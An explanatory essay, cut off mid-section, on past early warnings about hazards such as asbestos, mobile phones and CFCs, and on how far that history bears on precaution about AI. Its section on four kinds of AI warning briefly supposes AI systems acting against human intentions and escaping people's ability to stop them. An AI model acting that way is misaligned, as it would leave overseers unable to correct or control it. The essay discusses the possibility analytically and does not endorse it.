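# What past early warnings, heeded and ignored, imply for precaution about AI

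## What the historical record contains and what precaution means

An early warning is a reasoned claim that a technology may cause serious harm, made before anyone has established that it does. It may come from a scientist's journal paper, an inspector's report, or an employee's internal memo. Precaution means acting to reduce the possible harm while the evidence is still incomplete. Governments did little about asbestos dust and leaded petrol for decades after credible warnings. They acted faster on some other hazards, and a few times they acted on a warning that turned out to be wrong.

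Some researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do very serious harm, though the evidence for parts of that claim is thin. People who want restrictions anyway tend to cite asbestos or tobacco to explain why waiting for proof is a mistake, while their opponents cite scares about harms that never happened.

A missed warning is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. A false alarm is a warning that led to action, or to calls for action, and proved wrong. Regulators call these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively, terms borrowed from statistics. The warning lag is the time between the first credible warning and effective action.

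### Asbestos, from the first report to the ban

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Large-scale mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from the mineral. The history that follows comes mainly from *Asbestos*, by David Gee and Morris Greenberg. Gee visited asbestos plants as a trade union safety adviser, and Greenberg helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos.

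In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories in Britain, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly damaging workers' lungs. Because of this harm, a government medical inspector had examined asbestos dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane also saw that proof would be hard to get. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old hands who look fine, and that only good mortality statistics could show what had happened to the rest. Other women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. Politicians and officials routinely received these reports and did little about them, though nobody had refuted them.

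In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, treated a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the carding room when he started there. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial disease in 1906, but added that he had heard employers were now taking a good deal of trouble to control the dust, so the disease was less likely in future. The committee left asbestos off its list, and no one investigated the deaths of the nine workmates. In the same year a French inspector reported deaths among asbestos textile workers. Gee and Greenberg put the number at about 50, while Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001) gives 16 in one factory's first five years.

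The British Factory Department looked into asbestos twice in the 1910s and found too little evidence to go further. American and Canadian insurers judged similar facts differently, and by 1918 they were declining to cover asbestos workers.

In 1930 the inspectors Merewether and Price published the first health study of asbestos workers, which finally moved the government to act. Of the 363 people they examined, 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and none of those with less than four years did. This is dose-response evidence, in which more exposure goes with more harm, and it is hard to dispute. The study probably understated the problem, because the inspectors saw only people still well enough to work. In 1931 Britain brought in the world's first rules on asbestos dust, with medical checks and compensation. The rules covered only parts of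 the manufacturing process and ignored the people who installed asbestos, who often breathed in more of it. The authorities brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with 20 or more years of exposure to asbestos at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 a South African team reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, which is nearly always fatal, and traced earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Some victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, but new British rules in 1969 still took no account of cancer. Britain tightened its limits through the 1980s, partly because of a television documentary about a woman dying after a few months' work in an asbestos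 plant. It adopted a full ban in 1998 and put it into force in 1999, alongside a European Union (EU) ban that gave member states until 2005 to comply.

Commercial interest partly explains the delay, but Gee and Greenberg also describe a problem that would have misled honest people. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure and mesothelioma after about 40. By the time workers fall ill, the factory has usually become somewhat cleaner, so the company can attribute their illness to past conditions. Nobody can test that claim for another few decades, and by then the factory is cleaner again, so the company can repeat it. Murray made a version of this argument in 1906. At a New York conference in 1964, a study of the Rochdale factory supported the suggestion that the danger there might have disappeared.

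Gee and Greenberg, writing around 2000, put the expected toll in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the following 35 years. For Britain alone, Slavin (2006), in *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous*, cites an estimate of about 90,000 mesothelioma deaths between 1968 and 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. One study estimates that a ban in 1965, after the mesothelioma evidence had been accepted, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 expected victims there. The study was done for Greenpeace, so its figure deserves some caution, though the long delay between exposure and disease makes a large number plausible.

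The century usually cited as the lag between warning and ban for asbestos is accurate, but the first warning concerned one disease and the ban owed much to others. The 1931 rules, which were weak and barely enforced, came 33 years after Deane's report, and the British ban came 39 years after the mesothelioma paper. What Deane knew in 1898 would hardly have justified a ban, but it would have justified extractor fans and a proper count of the dead, both cheap and feasible at the time.

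Asbestos also did some good. It insulated boilers and went into brake linings. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could endanger. The editors had badly underestimated the deaths. They also assumed that nothing could replace asbestos, although some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool since the 1940s.

### The late-lessons reports

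The European Environment Agency, the EU body that supplies environmental information to policymakers, has published two large collections of such histories. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings*, appeared in 2001 and covers 14 cases, including fisheries, radiation, benzene, asbestos, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, industrial chemicals that persist in the environment) and BSE ("mad cow disease"). For each case, the authors had to identify when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, the resulting costs and benefits, and what lessons it offered.

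The editors looked for well-known hazards whose effects science had largely settled, and all 14 cases are missed warnings. They also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit some. The discussion turned to an American publication with about 25 examples, but when the editors asked for the strongest half dozen, the people who had recommended it declined. Most of the chapter authors had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote on ozone-depleting chemicals, had discovered the ozone hole. The agency was open about this involvement, which also meant that the authors knew their subjects.

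The second collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco, the pesticide DDT and others, along with newer and disputed subjects such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. The editor and his team chose the topics with advice from, among others, the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational health scientists. One of its founders, Irving Selikoff, had helped to establish the dangers of asbestos in the 1960s through his studies of insulation workers. The people who chose the cases came, broadly, from the same tradition as those who had given the warnings.

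The European Environment Agency's two volumes reach similar conclusions. *Twelve late lessons*, which closes the 2001 collection, found that enough information had usually existed well before regulators acted, but decision-makers either did not receive it or discounted it. Regulators acted years or decades later, sometimes more than a century later, and clear examples of precaution remained scarce even after the idea had a name. The volume offers no general answer on costs and benefits, which its contributors found the hardest question. In 2013 the agency reached a harsher conclusion, blaming slow and sometimes obstructive companies for much of the delay.

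The editors of 2001 boiled the histories down to twelve lessons. In plain words:

1. Allow for effects that nobody has thought of, as well as those you can estimate.
2. Pay for long-term monitoring and follow up early warnings with research.
3. Look for blind spots in the science and work to close them.
4. Don't let one discipline's habits keep out what the others know.
5. Judge a technology by how people really use it.
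6. Check the claimed benefits as hard as the risks.
7. Compare alternatives, and prefer options that are varied and easy to change.
8. Listen to workers, users and neighbours as well as specialists.
9. Take account of what different groups in society assume and value.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties while still hearing them.
11. Remove the institutional obstacles that slow down learning and action.
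12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing for ever.

The first lesson seems to demand the impossible, and the editors explain it by distinguishing risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The ozone hole was a case of ignorance for decades, because nobody had noticed that it was possible until scientists proposed the mechanism in 1974. Even so, the editors argue, chemists knew that the compounds responsible were new, lasted a very long time and would spread everywhere. A regulator could have treated those properties as a warning sign without knowing what the harm would be.

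Research, the second lesson, matters because "no evidence of harm" can mean that nobody has looked. British officials identified BSE in cattle in 1986, and an important part of their early position was the assumption that cows did not pass it to their calves. They did not start research to check this until 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass it on. But more research does not always settle things. On the Great Lakes of North America, repeated studies of crashing bird populations added more possible causes. The editors also concede that continuing to restrict a suspect chemical is not precautionary once good research has cleared it.

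### The search for false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner studied the missing half of the record, cases in which precaution had been a mistake. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four publications. Hansen and Tickner described the work again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's 2013 volume.

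A case counted as genuine only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it. The researchers looked for evidence first from international review panels, then from national ones, then in journals. Their full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
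| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| An alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Fixing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four cases were restrictions on a technology, and the other two were defences against a virus and a fungus. In 1977 the US required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats by a route that appears not to matter in people. American regulators also delayed for years in allowing food to be irradiated to kill bacteria, although reviews have since found such food safe to eat. In 1976, after a new influenza strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. It vaccinated about 40 million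 people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme stopped amid reports of a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did far less damage than feared.

A decision can also be reasonable even if the alarm behind it proves false. Hansen and Tickner note that three common theories about influenza all pointed to an epidemic after Fort Dix, and that, given the stakes, it is still not obvious that officials overreacted. Hansen and Tickner do fault the process for giving dissenters little hearing.

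Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few and that fear of them is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply in *Risk Analysis*, Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a known cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that another team might sort some cases differently.

The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the definition. Proving that something is harmless is difficult. According to the paper, the international agency that classifies carcinogens had found only one substance "probably not carcinogenic". A mistaken restriction may therefore remain among the 32 undecided cases for a long time. BSE is listed as undecided too, although the European Environment Agency included it among its missed warnings in 2001. Because the definition requires a regulator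 to have acted, it excludes the vaccine scare, in which a small 1998 study frightened parents, British vaccination rates fell and later research found no link to autism. In the broader sense of the term, that was plainly a harmful false alarm.

Four is therefore closer to a minimum than a total. The 88 are a collection of complaints, so four in 88 is not the rate at which precaution fails. The study does show that many of the complaints were poor. For example, people had listed air pollution, PCBs and the loss of the ozone layer as needless scares.

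### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle turns the case for early action into a rule. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when officials suspected that air pollution was killing forests but could not prove it. The practice is older. In London in 1854, the physician John Snow noticed that nearly all the cholera victims around Golden Square had been drinking from one pump, and he asked the authorities to disable it. They removed the handle the next day. Most medical experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce the bacterium responsible until 1884. But if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have annoyed some residents by making them walk farther for water.

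The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is the weak form of the principle because it rules out only one excuse for delay. Governments must still judge whether the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and whether the measure is worth its cost, and they must still make a case for acting.

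The strong form comes from the Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. They held that if an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that those who want to carry on the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. They did not require the threat to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

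In practice, the two forms differ most in what they require while the harm is uncertain. British inquiries in the 1910s found too little evidence against asbestos. Under the Rio wording, that finding could not by itself have excused inaction, but officials would still have had to argue for fans or exposure limits and defend the expense. Under the Wingspread wording, manufacturers would have had to show that the dust was safe. They could not have done so, because the diseases take 20 to 40 years to appear. A strict regulator would have made them wait for decades, which in hindsight would have been right.

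Food irradiation shows a drawback of the same rule. Toxicologists normally test a substance's safety by giving animals far more of it than people would get, but this failed because animals refused to eat heavily irradiated food. A developer who must prove safety but cannot produce the usual proof waits as long as the asbestos company would have, even though later reviews cleared irradiated food.

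Many positions lie between the two. At a North Sea conference in 1990, for example, governments agreed to act even without scientific evidence of a causal link. This goes further than Rio, but it applies only to substances that are toxic, last a long time and build up in living things. The European Environment Agency's editors suggest deciding how much proof each decision needs, from reasoned suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to who would bear the consequences of a mistake.

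### Four kinds of warning about AI

"AI is dangerous" is not one warning. The public argument runs at least four together, and they need different evidence.

Some warnings concern harm to individual users, such as when a person follows bad medical advice from a chatbot or becomes ill from depending on one. Researchers can identify the victims and compare heavy users with light ones, much as Merewether and Price compared workers by years of service.

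Misuse is different because a person intends the damage. An AI model might give an attacker skills he would otherwise lack for breaking into computer networks or making a dangerous pathogen. Testers can measure some of this before any attack by checking what a model can help with, but they can't measure how many people would want that help.

AI can cause economic and social disruption even if nobody misuses it and it has no faults. Like electricity, it is a general-purpose technology, meaning it has uses across most of the economy. If it works very well, it may put many people out of work or concentrate wealth and influence in few hands, and the gains and losses will fall on different people.

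The loss-of-control warning is that AI systems may act against human intentions and that people may be unable to reliably stop them. The mechanism behind the most severe version is speculative, because observation has so far confirmed only some steps in the theorized chain of events.

Doubts about the last of these are no reason to dismiss the first, and a well-documented harm to users does not make a catastrophe more likely. Rules on how chatbots treat teenagers would do nothing about pathogens. So the first thing to settle, in reasoning from the historical record to AI, is which warning is meant. After that a reader has to answer several more questions:

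- How much can a set of cases prove when the people who chose them were looking for missed warnings?
- Does this particular warning resemble the ones that proved right, and in respects that matter?
- What should count as evidence if no one can produce a table like the one from 1930, with years of exposure down one side and disease down the other?
- Who holds the evidence, and would they publish it if it were bad?
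- What would people lose if the warning were wrong and governments acted on it anyway?
- Which mistake would be easier to undo?
- Is there some equivalent of the extractor fan, a measure cheap enough to be worth taking before the argument is over?

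## Working out how much weight the record can bear

Experts warned about asbestos, officials ignored them, and the experts were right. That history would make most people wary of telling a worried inspector to wait, but even a hundred like it would not show that experts who warn about AI are probably right.

An editor who starts from known harms and looks for people who foresaw them can learn about officials ignoring true warnings. But the editor can't estimate what share of all warnings are true, because this method misses warnings about harms that never happened.

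### An invented thousand warnings

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that over several decades scientists, inspectors and campaigners issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. Officials act on 20 of the true warnings and ignore the other 30. They act on 50 of the 950 false warnings and ignore the other 900.

A public agency now publishes a casebook of the 30 true warnings that officials ignored. They ignored 930 warnings in all, of which about 3% were right, compared with 5% of all warnings. Because the casebook leaves out the false warnings, its readers will think it is foolish to ignore any warning.

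Then an industry group publishes its own casebook on the 50 false warnings that officials acted on, and every entry is an expensive blunder. Both books are accurate, but nobody could work out the 5% from either one or from both together.

You can't even work out from the agency's casebook how often officials ignored true warnings. They ignored 60%, but calculating that figure requires counting the 20 warnings they heeded, which the casebook leaves out. The agency's 2001 volume has the same gap, since all 14 of its cases are missed warnings. Such a collection does support the claim that when officials ignored a true warning of this sort, the delay was long and the damage was great. Anyone planning for a hazard can use that, whatever the odds that the hazard is real.

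The next step is to ask what distinguishes true warnings from false ones. Sutcliffe (2014), in *Don’t let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, admires the late-lessons reports but still wonders how to tell "a nutter from an early warning". Suppose some feature, perhaps measurements on people already exposed, appears in half of the true warnings and a tenth of the false ones. Being five times as common in true warnings makes it a very good indicator. In the invented thousand, 25 true warnings and 95 false ones have the feature, so about 21% of the 120 warnings with it are true.

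So the feature has raised the chance from 5% to 21%, and nearly four in five of the warnings that have it are still false. A warning would need two such features, independent of each other, to get past even odds. (A chance of 21% may still be plenty to act on if the harm is large and the remedy cheap.)

A casebook of true warnings can't establish the factor of five, because that also requires counting how often the feature appears among false warnings. In the European Environment Agency's histories, companies tended to deny the hazard. But companies also have good reason to deny false warnings, so a denial by itself tells us very little.

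### Four in 88, and the lists that critics keep

Hansen and colleagues confirmed four false alarms, but they started from 88 complaints, not from all warnings. Nobody has counted all the warnings or all the restrictions that regulators have imposed as a precaution, so we can't calculate what share of the warnings were false or what share of the restrictions were mistaken.

In the invented thousand, officials acted on 70 warnings and 50 of them were false, so 71% of their precautions were mistakes. A team checking the critics' complaints in that world might confirm 4% of them or 90%, depending on how carefully the critics had chosen their cases.

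The lists that critics compile have the casebook's flaw in reverse. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health, starts with a 1959 panic over cranberries and treats the 1989 panic over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, as the high point. The review collects only unfounded scares, so it can't show how often scares turn out to be unfounded. Similarly, a list of failed predictions of doom can be accurate in every entry and still give no idea how many predictions came true.

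Some of the entries are also doubtful. Nitrites preserve cured meat but can form carcinogens in the body. Critics listed this worry as an unfounded scare, but the official response to it seems reasonable. According to Hansen and Tickner, American officials decided against a ban because nitrites prevent botulism. In 1978 they instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens.

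### Warnings collected before the verdict

To learn how often warnings prove valid, somebody has to collect them without regard to how they turned out, and then wait. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came fairly close. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 over the health risks of technology, which Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book, and judged them again a generation later. According to a review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

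That is 58%, far above the invented 5%, and it is probably the best figure available. It still needs care, because Lawless chose cases that had become public controversies. That would have excluded a report like Lucy Deane's, which officials received and did nothing about, along with any number of bad ideas that no journalist thought worth printing. There was also some further selection, since the summary of Mazur's project on Grantome, a database of research grants, refers to a collection of more than 40 cases, and he used 31.

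The sample is also small. Even if the 31 were a random draw, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. His book was one of the four main sources for the 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen's team accepted only four cases from all their sources. The team must therefore have either rejected most of Mazur's 13 false alarms or never assessed them.

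### Mobile phones as a forward test

The European Environment Agency's 2013 late-lessons report allows another check because, alongside settled cases, it included several warnings whose outcome nobody yet knew. These concerned genetically modified products, nanotechnologies, new pesticides, the plastics chemical bisphenol A, and mobile phones. The agency chose these cases before the evidence was in, so hindsight could not have influenced the selection. Mobile phones make the best test because researchers have since collected so much data on them.

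Hardell, Carlberg and Gee set out the warning in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*. Hardell had led the Swedish studies that raised the alarm, and Gee, who co-wrote the asbestos history, had started the late-lessons project. Most of their evidence came from case-control studies, in which researchers find people with a disease, match them with similar people who don't have it, and ask both groups about their past. In the pooled Swedish studies, people who had first used a mobile phone more than ten years before had 2.5 times the usual odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour. For those who had started before age 20, the figure was 3.1.

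Interphone, a 13-country study that cost nearly €20 million, gave a weaker signal. Its heaviest users, with at least 1,640 hours of calls (about half an hour a day for ten years), had 1.4 times the usual odds of glioma. The investigators disagreed so much about what this meant that the overall results came out four years after the national ones. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed phone radiation as a possible cause of cancer in humans.

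The European Environment Agency had issued a guarded warning about mobile phones in 2007 and a firmer one in 2009. It asked people to text or use hands-free sets. It also asked governments to put warnings on phones, reconsider the exposure limits and pay for research, perhaps through a small levy on phones.

This must have looked familiar to anyone who knew the asbestos story. The heaviest users seemed to be the worst affected, the disease took a long time to appear, scientists disagreed, and the industry was slow to act.

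*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), a review commissioned by the World Health Organization, pooled 63 articles from 1994 to 2022. People who used mobile phones had 1.01 times the glioma risk of people who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls. In the studies least open to bias, the ratio was 0.95 for people with ten or more years of use. The reviewers concluded, with "moderate certainty", that phones probably do not cause glioma.

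Faulty memory is one likely reason the earlier studies pointed the other way. Someone with a tumour on the left side of the head may well come to believe that he always held the phone there. Karipidis and colleagues note that some studies found extra tumours on the side where people said they held the phone and a matching shortage on the other side, which, taken at face value, would mean that phones protected the other half of the brain.

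The other check uses cancer registries. If half of all adults had used phones for ten years, and this had multiplied their risk of glioma by 2.5, total gliomas would have risen by about 75%. The registries show no such rise. The simulation studies that the reviewers consulted found that a relative risk above 1.5 after ten years was implausible, given the number of tumours recorded in several countries.

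Hardell and colleagues had objected to this kind of check in advance, because other causes of brain cancer may change over the same years and nobody knows how phone radiation would cause a tumour. The objection is fair for a small effect, but to hide a 75% rise, another cause would have had to decline at just the right rate in several countries at once.

The latest update, *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*, appeared in the *New Zealand Medical Journal* in July 2026. According to Humtsoe's *Decades of fear debunked* (2026), it covers 13 systematic reviews commissioned by the WHO and again finds no link between phones and cancers of the brain, head or neck.

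Not everyone agrees. Carlberg and Hardell (2017), in *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk*, had concluded that the radiation does cause glioma. A more recent critique, *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, accuses the WHO's reviewers of leaving out most of the relevant work on one kind of cell damage. It cites a bibliography of 367 papers, 89% of which report an effect. But a count of positive papers has much the same weakness as a casebook, since researchers find it easier to publish an effect than the lack of one. In the related field of genetic damage, Karipidis and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 225 studies in which the better studies found smaller effects.

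The animal research is harder to dismiss. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, a review that the WHO partly funded, refers to the radiation's "carcinogenicity" and says that, without a better understanding of the mechanism, it is unclear which measure of exposure to use in estimating the risk to people.

The official label may not change soon. Advisers to IARC have recommended a new evaluation as a high priority, according to EMF-Portal, a database on electromagnetic fields. But the next meetings that IARC (2026) lists, up to October 2027, are about cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium. The US government has opened its own inquiry, but IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) expresses doubt that it will add much.

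The claim that ten years of phone use more than doubles the risk of glioma is almost certainly wrong. A very small effect, or one that takes forty years to appear, is still possible. Hardell and colleagues point out that scientists needed almost 50 years to be sure that the atomic bombs in Japan had caused brain tumours among the survivors, and heavy mobile phone use goes back only to the late 1990s.

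One of the agency's own warnings could prove wrong without adding to its count of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner filed mobile phones under "the jury is still out". Even if phones are eventually cleared, they might not count as a false alarm, because the definition requires a regulator to have taken measures, and Hardell and colleagues complained that governments had hardly reacted. The case would instead move to the category for alarms without regulation.

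Phones are only one of the agency's live warnings, and choosing the best-measured one is also selective. Others, such as the warning about bisphenol A, may hold up better. Bisphenol A belongs to a group of chemicals that can disturb the body's hormones, and WHO's *State of the Science of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals 2026* (2026) is meant to show policymakers where concerns about that group are now greatest. Still, people who knew the missed warnings better than almost anyone picked out phones as a similar new case, and they were probably wrong.

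### Alarm about new media

The worry about phones concerned radiation, a physical agent like asbestos dust. Fears about what a technology does to people's minds and habits have a separate history. *Social media and moral panics* lists penny dreadfuls (cheap, lurid Victorian serials), pinball machines, comic books and "video nasties" (violent films on home video) as earlier causes of alarm, usually about harm to the young.

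The psychologist Amy Orben described the pattern in 2020 as a Sisyphean cycle. A new medium becomes popular, parents worry, and politicians ask researchers for answers. Psychologists start more or less from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from radio to smartphones. They produce answers slowly, and the public starts worrying about something newer before those answers are much use. Orben holds her own discipline partly responsible. In a passage that *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes, she urges psychologists to consider whether their part in these cycles is "bringing a net benefit to society and academia".

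These episodes are the closest we have to a set of false alarms about AI, since they too concern information technologies that spread quickly into homes. They are a poor set, however, because many of the fears were never properly refuted. Orben complains that research arrives too late to settle the question, which also delays any rules the technology needs. The fears about social media, the most recent case, are still in dispute, so they can't yet be counted as either false alarms or justified warnings.

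A fear may also fade for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the idea of "privacy panic cycles" to AI. Worries about technologies from early portable cameras to drones and wearable devices rose and then subsided as people got used to them, and some current worries about AI may do the same. But people who no longer mind being photographed by strangers have still lost some privacy.

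This research does show that people are easily alarmed by new technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people worry less about a technology's effect on the young if they have personal experience of it. The paper adds that a new technology may still be dangerous. In the invented thousand, unease among people who grew up without a technology would accompany true and false warnings about equally often, so the 5% would stay at 5%. That is a reason to give general public unease about AI little weight in either direction, but it has no bearing on a warning based on tests of an AI model. Because these panics were mostly about effects on young users, they are better evidence about chatbots and teenagers than about engineered pathogens or loss of control.

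### What the record can do to a prior

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The feature that was five times as common in true warnings as in false ones changes different priors by very different amounts.

| Chance that a warning is true, before | Chance after finding the feature |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% (the invented figure) | 21% |
| 20% | 56% |
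| 58% (Mazur's 18 of 31) | 87% |

People who agree about the feature can therefore end up at 5% or at 87%. Most of the disagreement lies in which row they choose as the starting figure for AI. That choice has to rest on evidence about AI, because no collection of past hazards can settle it. Mazur's figure, for example, is for health scares that made the news between 1948 and 1971, including DDT, and it would be strange to apply it to the claim that AI systems will one day escape human control.

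The record can still correct that figure, mostly by showing how little we can infer from official reactions. Some people argue that governments have looked at the AI warnings and are not especially worried. That is only weak evidence of safety. Among the thousand invented warnings, officials ignored 60% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones, so learning that they had ignored a warning would lower its chance of being true from 5% to about 3%.

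Official neglect makes a warning more likely to be true only if officials ignore true warnings more often than false ones, so it isn't enough to reply, as some do, that officials ignored the asbestos inspectors too. Officials may ignore true warnings more often where a company has buried the evidence, but somebody has to show that it did.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% and then reads all 14 histories from 2001. If she based that figure partly on the authorities' lack of concern, she has reason to raise it slightly. She has much more reason to doubt that the authorities would act in time if the warning were true.

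## Comparing a warning about AI with past early warnings

The historical record can't give the odds that a warning about AI is true, but a reader can still compare that warning with an old one. The reader needs to choose the points of comparison before choosing the old warning. Otherwise, someone who already fears AI will pick asbestos, where companies also denied the danger, and someone who doesn't will pick mobile phones, which probably never caused the brain tumours people warned about.

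### Clarke and Eddy's 24 factors

Richard Clarke, who once ran counter-terrorism and cyber security at the White House, and R.P. Eddy, another former National Security Council official, proposed a set of points for comparing warnings in *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth. The first half of the book covers past cases, including Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The second half covers seven possible catastrophes, including AI, according to Garber's (2017) review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*.

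One method for assessing warnings uses 24 factors drawn from past cases, grouped under the warner, the decision makers, the hazard and the critics. According to a summary published by IBM, each factor is scored as high, medium, low or absent. There is no formula for weighing the factors, so the analyst has to use judgement.

The person giving the warning matters most. Clarke told Big Think that a Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data, usually from a programme she runs herself, and who has typically never predicted a disaster before. Decision makers go wrong when nobody is clearly responsible for responding, when they have their own agenda, or when they can't follow the argument. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, took his calculations about Madoff to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times, and the lawyers there didn't understand them. People may also be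 reluctant to act on a warning when the hazard is complicated, enormous or unprecedented. Clarke asks whether critics dispute the data or reject the warning out of hand, and whether somebody is paying them.

He believes this template can begin to separate the people who are right from the Chicken Littles. But many of the factors only explain why officials ignore a warning. "Initial occurrence syndrome", for example, means that people disbelieve in an event because it has never happened before, which they would do just as readily if the warning were false. Only a few factors, mainly the warner's expertise, the data and the quality of the critics' replies, bear on whether the warning is true.

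Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the scheme to the warning about Madoff, one of the book's own cases. The warner scored high and the decision makers moderate, but the warning and the critics scored low, so the reviewer would have given a correct warning fairly low priority. The reviewer, a professional investor, adds that thousands of competent people warn about particular companies, and that those who turn out to be right look much like those who turn out to be wrong. The scheme kept producing "a firm 'maybe'" for several other warnings, including one about dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water.

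The chapter on AI covers the concerns of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy them. Clarke and Eddy write that nearly every expert expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. Bayesian Investor objects that fewer than half of experts expect this. Yudkowsky doesn't fit Clarke's portrait well, since nobody can collect data on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

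### Six features and how to score them

A shorter list that separates whether a warning was true from whether it was neglected is easier to use. An analyst first states the warning narrowly enough that it could turn out to be wrong, then dates it and scores it only on what people knew at that date. The analyst applies the same procedure to at least one warning that proved false. The scores aren't added up, because a high score on one feature can't make up for a low score on another.

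The first thing to compare is who is giving the warning, because people who work directly with a hazard or run the experiments know things that outsiders don't. Clarke's most useful test, reported by MIT News, is whether the people warning give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

Someone who could lose money or freedom by giving a warning deserves a more patient hearing than someone selling a solution, although people selling solutions are sometimes right.

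To assess a warning's mechanism, an analyst can list the steps from cause to harm and mark each one as observed in the world, tested in a laboratory or only argued. If a harm requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. If three independent chains of this kind could each lead to the same harm, the chance that at least one is completed is about 42%. People who argue about AI often disagree about whether the danger requires one long chain of steps or could come about in many ways.

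Harm already seen is the plainest feature. Somebody has fallen ill or lost something, and an investigator can ask how.

The last two, latency and reversibility, affect how much harm waiting for proof could do, not whether the warning is true. When a harm takes as long to appear as mesothelioma, proof arrives too late for the people already exposed. If a harm is easy to reverse, a government can be wrong for a while and still undo the damage.

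### A theory about spray cans

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safer replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. CFCs don't burn, and they react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foams.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained in *Nature* why that stability was a problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

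Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

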